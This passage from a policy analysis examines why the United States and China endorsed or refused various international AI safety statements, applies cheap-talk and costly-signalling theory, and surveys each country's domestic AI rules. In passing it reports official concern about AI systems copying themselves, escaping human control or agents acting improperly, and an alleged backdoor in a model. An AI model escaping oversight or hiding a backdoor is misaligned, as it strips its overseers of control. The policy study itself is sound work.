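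None of the four explanations works well on its own. The best account combines the administration in office with the wording of the text, because India's text left out the language on multilateralism, inclusion and sustainability that Washington reportedly disliked in Paris. But by February 2026 Washington had also gained commercial and diplomatic reasons to please the host.

### The first two REAIM texts

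China endorsed the call to action from The Hague in February 2023 but not the Blueprint from Seoul in September 2024. The Biden administration endorsed both, and South Korea helped to host both summits. The Blueprint was more specific about what governments should do, and it added nuclear weapons and weapons of mass destruction. If countries signed because they shared a fear of the risks, China should have found the Blueprint more attractive. Its decision not to endorse is what we would expect if countries drop out as the texts demand more of them.

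China's alternatives had changed too. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, says the General Assembly first considered military AI as a subject in its session beginning in 2024, though smaller groups outside the UN had already discussed it. When governments met in The Hague, a state that preferred the UN had no Assembly resolution on military AI to support. By the Seoul summit, one was only months away, and China almost certainly voted for it that December. China had also suspended nuclear arms talks with the United States in July 2024, which may have made it less willing to accept nuclear language from an American ally.

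This pair has the same weakness as Bletchley and Seoul. In both pairs, the later text described dangers more concretely and set more detailed standards, so China could have been reacting to either change. The Lima sentence helps to separate the two. It names nuclear use but makes only one narrow demand, and China accepted it, so the mention of a catastrophe evidently did not deter China.

### Lima and the UN resolution on nuclear command

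Both governments accepted the Lima affirmation, but neither voted for the broader UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 that quoted it. The resolution placed the affirmation in the context of military AI, a link that neither main readout had made in its words on nuclear use.

The Assembly described almost the same danger as the Lima text, but at greater length, and asked for much more. By the time of the vote, Trump had replaced Biden. Mexico led the resolution, whereas Washington and Beijing had negotiated the Lima wording themselves. The American vote against the resolution could therefore reflect the new administration, the different sponsor or the heavier demands.

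The United Nations lists nine countries that voted against the resolution, six of which have nuclear weapons. France and Britain voted no even though the resolution approvingly quotes their own policy of human control. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the text or abstained. The American no vote is therefore unlikely to have purely American causes, and a Biden administration might have voted the same way.

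### A cleaner test of the change of president

The votes on AI in the military domain better isolate the effect of the change in US administration, because they were on the same subject and only a year apart. The United States almost certainly voted yes under Biden in 2024, and it voted no under Trump in 2025. China almost certainly voted yes both times.

The 2025 version of the text had changed slightly but still required little. The Arms Control Association quotes the American delegation as objecting to an "unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". The delegation seems to have worried about where the talks might lead.

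The United States backed all ten texts in the table under Biden and four of nine under Trump, while China backed six in each period. The American change is large, but the two administrations did not face equivalent texts. Biden's officials wrote two of the ten and helped to shape others. Only one text that names a catastrophe came up under Trump, so his record is very weak evidence of how his administration treats such texts in general.

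### Sponsors and demands across the table

A text's sponsor is a poor guide to whether China or the United States backed it. Excluding the two bilateral texts, China backed seven of the 11 that the United States or one of its treaty allies led or helped to lead. The United States backed both texts that China led. Under Trump, it turned down texts led by France, by Spain, and by the Netherlands with South Korea, all allies, but accepted one from India and one from China.

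Sponsors can still matter in particular cases. On November 25, 2026, a UN committee approved a Russian draft that affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and addressed support for the panel and the Dialogue. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft faced far more opposition than the panel's members had nine months earlier. The new opponents, including Japan, Norway and Switzerland, may have distrusted Russia. But the EU also complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process in advance, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. EconoTimes does not give China's vote, so the draft is not in the table.

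Whether a text is demanding matches China's choices best. China backed all 12 texts in the table that are not demanding under the rule above and none of the seven that are: the Political Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement, the Blueprint, both resolutions on autonomous weapons, the resolution on nuclear command and the A Coruña text.

That result is suspiciously neat, because anyone deciding which texts are demanding already knows how China chose. Two more texts could easily be classed as demanding. The American UN resolution of March 2024, which China co-sponsored, encourages incident reporting and testing before release. The call from The Hague has 25 points about how armed forces should behave, which some readers would consider fairly detailed. If both count as demanding, the pattern is weaker but still present, since China backed two of the nine demanding texts and all ten of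 the others.

The same rule works less well for the United States. Biden's administration backed all four demanding texts it faced, while Trump's backed none of the three it faced. Trump's administration also refused two texts that required little, the Paris statement and the 2025 resolution on AI in the military domain. How much a text demands seems to affect the US decision mainly when the president already dislikes international rules.

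### Why 19 texts cannot settle it

There are only 19 texts, and they are not independent tests. Four are UN resolutions from two series, and three come from REAIM summits. A government that votes one way on a resolution will usually vote the same way the next year. Only five texts name a catastrophe, and there are at least four possible explanations, so almost any theory will fit some pair of texts.

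The result also depends on which texts are excluded. The table omits the Paris Call of November 2026 because it is unclear whether China had a real chance to join. The Paris Call names loss of control as well as nuclear and biological weapons, and neither government signed it. If the table included it, each government would have backed two of the six texts that name catastrophic harm.

A larger difficulty is that governments help write the statements they later endorse, while the table is set out as if the wording were settled before they chose. A government may agree to a text only after its diplomats have removed the passage on catastrophe, and it then looks as if the government simply happened to like a harmless statement. If American officials did get existential risk kept out of the Paris statement, the "No" in the Paris row partly reflects American preferences, even though the United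 States refused to sign. A government may also accept a passage on catastrophe in exchange for something else, as China may have done at Bletchley to get the passages on developing countries.

Earlier drafts would help show who asked for what, but they rarely become public. On February 7, 2025, three days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris, EU officials were already circulating its statement as the text "to be adopted", with only a minor update to the title. The New Delhi draft that the Council of the EU sent to member states is marked "revised", so at least one earlier version existed. If India dropped a passage on severe risks from that version, outsiders cannot see the change. The autonomous weapons talks of November 2026 are a rare exception, because Løvold recorded the successive wordings.

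The table omits proposals that were dropped before anyone drafted a text. A host who learns that Washington or Beijing will refuse a statement on loss of control may not write one. If many such proposals were dropped, the table makes both governments look more willing to name catastrophic risks than they are. But the dropped proposals may have been mostly about trade, human rights or UN powers, in which case the table omits disagreements unrelated to catastrophic risk.

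## Can a non-binding signature show that a government fears catastrophe?

The pattern of signatures is hard to interpret partly because a government gives up so little by signing. Economists and political scientists have found that whether outsiders can learn something from such a statement depends on what the speaker gains by being believed and what it would lose by going back on its word. What a government does at home is often better evidence than a signature, because acting on a fear of AI may require it to give up growth or annoy its own companies.

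### When free words carry information

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it requires no sacrifice and commits the sender to nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Unless the two want exactly the same thing, the sender has a reason to distort the truth, and the receiver knows this. The paper shows that the sender will then reveal only a rough range in which the truth lies.

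Suppose a government's real concern about AI lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely, and it wants others to think it is 10 points more concerned than it is. Listeners would expect it to exaggerate any exact figure, but it can credibly choose between two messages, "low" for anything below 30 and "high" for anything above. Listeners who hear "low" guess 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "high" guess 65. A government at exactly 30 would like others to believe 40, which is equally far from both guesses, so it does not care which message it sends. Governments below 30 do better with "low" and those above 30 with "high", so none has a reason to lie. If the government wanted to seem 25 or more points more concerned than it was, listeners would learn nothing from either message.

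Sobel and Crawford also found that messages can carry more information when the two sides' preferences are closer. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when interests are identical, and talk is worthless when they are directly opposed. The United States and China are in between. Both would suffer if one of them mistook an AI accident for an attack, but each would benefit if the other slowed down out of caution. They might therefore believe each other's claim that a catastrophe is possible, as both said at Bletchley, but not a claim about how likely it is.

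A statement with no binding force can be more informative when it might provoke another state. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models a crisis in which a threatened state can find new allies, build up its arms or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. Making a threat is therefore risky, so rivals can learn something about a government's intentions from its words alone. The model doesn't help much with AI statements, because no country is likely to arm itself against a government for saying that AI could be dangerous.

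### Signals that cost something

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their words believable. They can tie their hands with a public commitment, so that audiences at home will punish them if they break it. Or they can sink costs by spending up front, for example on mobilising troops. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal, but he noted that real leaders sometimes do and that the model does not explain why.

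CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied a longer version of this list to AI.

| Kind of signal | When the government pays | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public promises to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing of algorithms, large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
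| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover them | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

CSET counts votes in multilateral bodies as tying hands, so it would presumably count an endorsement too. That is reasonable only if somebody would punish the government for breaking its word. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. They were discussing a much harder promise (not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival), but their doubt applies at least as well to a summit statement that few voters have heard of. They also note that a government's intentions can change with its personnel. The United States almost certainly switched from yes to no on military AI at the UN within a year, and there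 is little sign that anyone punished it.

A government that takes a danger seriously may still prefer a non-binding text. Such texts are easier to agree on, intrude less on sovereignty and let governments with different interests compromise. They also suit subjects that nobody understands well yet, since governments can change course as they learn. The Bletchley Declaration's non-binding form is therefore not evidence that its signatories were insincere, though it makes it hard to tell which were sincere.

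### A worked example with made-up numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a government is seriously concerned about an AI catastrophe. A concerned government would sign a certain statement with probability 0.9. An unconcerned one would sign with probability 0.7, because signing requires little of the government and looks responsible. All the numbers in this example are invented.

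If an observer thinks a government has a 50 per cent chance of being concerned about catastrophe, and would sign with probability 0.9 if concerned and 0.7 if unconcerned, then the chance that it is concerned and signs is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the chance that it is unconcerned and signs is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If it signs, the chance that it is concerned is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.35), or about 56 per cent, only slightly higher than the observer's initial estimate.

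Now suppose the government does something costly, such as holding back a profitable model. A concerned government would do this with probability 0.4 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.05. By the same calculation, the probability that the government is concerned is 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.025), or about 89 per cent.

| What the observer sees | Probability if concerned | Probability if unconcerned | Estimate afterwards |
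|---|---|---|---|
| It signs | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| It does not sign | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |
| It does the costly thing | 0.4 | 0.05 | 89% |
| It does not do the costly thing | 0.6 | 0.95 | 39% |

How much the observer learns from an act depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. That ratio is 8 to 1 for the costly act and 9 to 7 for the signature, so the observer would need eight or nine signatures to learn as much as from one costly act. Even that assumes each signature is a separate decision, but a government that has signed one vague statement will probably sign the next for the same reasons.

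In this example, a refusal to sign changes the estimate more than a signature does, because the calculation is based on the assumption that a concerned government would nearly always sign. That assumption is often false. Britain, for instance, refused to sign the Paris statement and complained that it said too little about security.

An act that requires sacrifice can also mislead if the government had another reason for it. Suppose an unconcerned government would take the same step with probability 0.3, perhaps to hurt a rival or punish a company it dislikes. The estimated probability that the government fears catastrophe then rises to only about 57 per cent, hardly more than after a signature. Much of the domestic evidence from both countries has this weakness.

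### What China has done at home

China's fullest official list of AI dangers is its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee publishes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. In the first version, from September 2024, the drafters said they could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). About four months earlier, China had stayed out of the Seoul statement, in which ministers described one of the same dangers, a model that copies itself. The framework is good evidence that disbelief in this danger wasn't China's reason for staying out.

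The second version, from September 2025, goes further. It describes a sudden leap in machine intelligence and adds "preventing loss of control" to its governing principles. It also warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes keeping such information out of training data. It suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival.

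Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, concluded that the second version was written mainly for domestic readers. The regulator released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, not at the UN meetings a week later, and the first version had already led to standards work inside China. The official English translation and the reference to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative suggest that it was also partly diplomatic. Its mainly domestic audience makes it better evidence of fear than a summit signature, because Beijing has little to gain from pretending to its own standards committees that it is afraid.

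The framework is not binding, however, and it covers nearly thirty risks. China's binding AI rules have mostly been about politically sensitive content. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the regulator has not rushed to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, relying instead on yearly updates to the framework. The third version came out on September 14, 2026. Xinhua's official notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), mentions an updated risk classification and the aim of keeping AI safe and controllable, but names no particular danger.

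The rules on AI agents, which act with much less supervision than chatbots, are more specific. In May 2026 Chinese regulators told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk, The Straits Times reported. Such a loss of control is a more ordinary worry than machines competing with humanity. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, reports that planned standards for agents also mainly address near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

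China's leaders have talked for years about losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of the quotations. MIRI, an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI, was looking for encouraging statements, so its list is not a fair sample. In July 2023, before Bletchley, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people needed a way to stop it at critical moments. Three years later Xi told a Shanghai conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". A major think tank affiliated with the Chinese state was less concerned. According to AI Safety in China, it accepted that very advanced AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

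The main evidence against serious Chinese concern is Beijing's support for open models. The 2025 framework acknowledges that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but the only remedy it proposes is better assessment of security flaws. Beijing has not restricted open models, and doing so would hurt Chinese companies, which use them to win customers abroad.

*China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator AiSeek, reports that China's economic planning agency described new AI safety standards in November 2026. They would cover AI from development to deployment and would probably apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Strict rules would be stronger evidence that the government fears catastrophe than a non-binding signature, because they could slow these companies while they are trying to catch up with American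 ones. So far the standards are only a plan, with no published text or timetable.

### What the United States has done at home

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, on early government access to frontier models places few demands on the companies. Tanner and colleagues note that it expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency are in charge, while the standards institute that houses the federal model testers only advises. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. This is fairly good evidence that the administration worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks, but much weaker evidence of any other concern.

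In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration chose to extend this Biden-era testing programme when it could have let it lapse. But the agreements require little of the government, and it is unclear whether the testing will be connected to the June order.

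Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It calls for an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but also for ending contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Some companies set such limits for safety reasons, so this part of the memorandum is evidence that the administration is not cautious about AI.

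The export order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models is the closest either government has come to making a sacrifice. The U.S. government issued it on June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model from the public altogether. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to Brookings. The order hurt a leading American company and undercut the administration's campaign to sell American AI abroad. But given the administration's dispute with Anthropic and its rivalry with China, it might well have issued the order even if it didn't fear catastrophe.

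Trump's dismissals of extinction fears suggest that he isn't worried about catastrophe, but like a non-binding signature, they don't commit him to anything. A president who wants to avoid regulation has a reason to belittle the danger whatever he believes, although one who was seriously worried would probably choose milder words than "sick conspiracy".

### Which dangers appear on both sides

Officials in both countries have written or spoken about cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control, but not with equal emphasis.

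| Danger | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | State security minister's warning, September 2026 | Trump's June 2026 order |
| Biological misuse | 2025 framework | Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded; Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan |
| Loss of control | 2024 and 2025 frameworks, 2026 guidelines on agents, Xi's speeches | Biden's 2023 order; under Trump, mostly the incident channel with China |

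Among the dangers of AI, current US and Chinese policies overlap most on cyberattacks, which are also where each country most obviously fears the other. The Chinese minister, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure, while Scott Bessent has warned of attacks using Chinese models. Two governments can both worry about AI-assisted hacking and still have little wish to cooperate if each thinks the other is the likely hacker.

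The most systematic comparison of the two countries' texts is by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars, company white papers and reports on new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people, so their results are a useful check on the summit statements.

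Researchers who read both languages went through each document line by line and labelled passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. This produced 430 quotations, 241 of them Chinese. Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate a formal measure of how consistently different people applied the labels, so another team might have labelled some passages differently.

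The countries overlapped strongly on the risks of unreliable systems and of users not being told enough about how a system works, which have little to do with catastrophe. The overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, a category that included weapons, cyberattacks and AI that evades control, and weak on privacy. The countries agreed less on what to do. They broadly shared the ideas of consulting outside groups and using AI to improve safety, overlapped moderately on testing and outside audits, and had little in common on liability or formal risk assessments.

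The details on dangerous capabilities reveal more than the rating. Both countries' documents mention chemical and biological weapons, but the American ones do so more often and discuss how much an AI system would add to what a terrorist could already do. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", a category that also included gambling and pornography. Chinese drafters included AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a draft safety standard in 2024 but removed them from a later draft. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese documents about models that copy themselves or escape oversight, but far more in the American ones.

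Those findings are now partly out of date, because Trump has rescinded Biden's executive order, which supplied much of the American material, and the study predates the first Chinese framework. If researchers repeated it today, they would probably find more about loss of control in the Chinese government's documents and less in the American government's, though American companies still write about it at length. Nearly half of the Chinese quotations came from companies, so the study is also an imperfect measure of the Chinese government's views.

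### Common ground or tactics?

Xiao, of Tsinghua University, argued in September 2026 that the two governments were beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety, citing Trump's June order and memorandum and a speech in which Xi devoted one of four main parts to safety. The strongest objection is that both governments treat AI safety largely as a matter of national security, and each sees the other as a main threat. Xiao's own account of growing mistrust supports this objection. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, and Alibaba banned internal use of Claude after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in it.

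Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, think experts from both countries could compare ways of testing for cyberattacks, weapons misuse and serious failures in critical infrastructure without either side making concessions. Their model is the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. In their view, each government already wanted to keep humans in control, and the two negotiated only when and how to say so. Because each government already wants the policy, a sceptic could say that such a statement changes nothing, but people can also believe it, since neither government gains by lying about it.

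Others suspect that talk of safety is partly a way to hold a rival back. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises a warning from Cai Cuihong of Fudan University that China would not accept risk assessments "defined unilaterally by the US", and that AI security should not become an excuse for restricting open models, cloud services and scientific exchange. The state-run Global Times was harsher and called Anthropic's appeal to slow AI development a "Cold War" tactic, according to The Straits Times. Some American proposals give Chinese critics reason for suspicion. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants tighter export controls as well as safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development.

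The best reply to Cai is that Cai's own list of subjects for cooperation includes cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and AI in nuclear command. A person can distrust American motives and still think the dangers are real. McGuire's proposal would also place modest limits on American AI, which suggests that slowing China down is not its only aim.

American sceptics make a similar case against Beijing. After Bletchley, Bill Drexel warned against reading much into China's attendance, and a sceptic today could add that Xi's speeches on human control also promote China as a leader of AI governance. Sheehan and Singer give the best answer. They note that Chinese officials have put the same fears into technical guidance for their own developers, which has little propaganda value. But even they judged that China gives more weight to development than to risk, in both its statements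 and its actions.

An act that neither rivalry nor publicity could explain would be better evidence of fear than a signature. The United States has come closest by limiting Mythos 5 to approved users even inside the country, but those limits grew out of an order aimed at foreigners, so rivalry may still be part of the reason for them. China could stop a Chinese company from releasing an open model because terrorists might learn from it, but it is not known to have done so.
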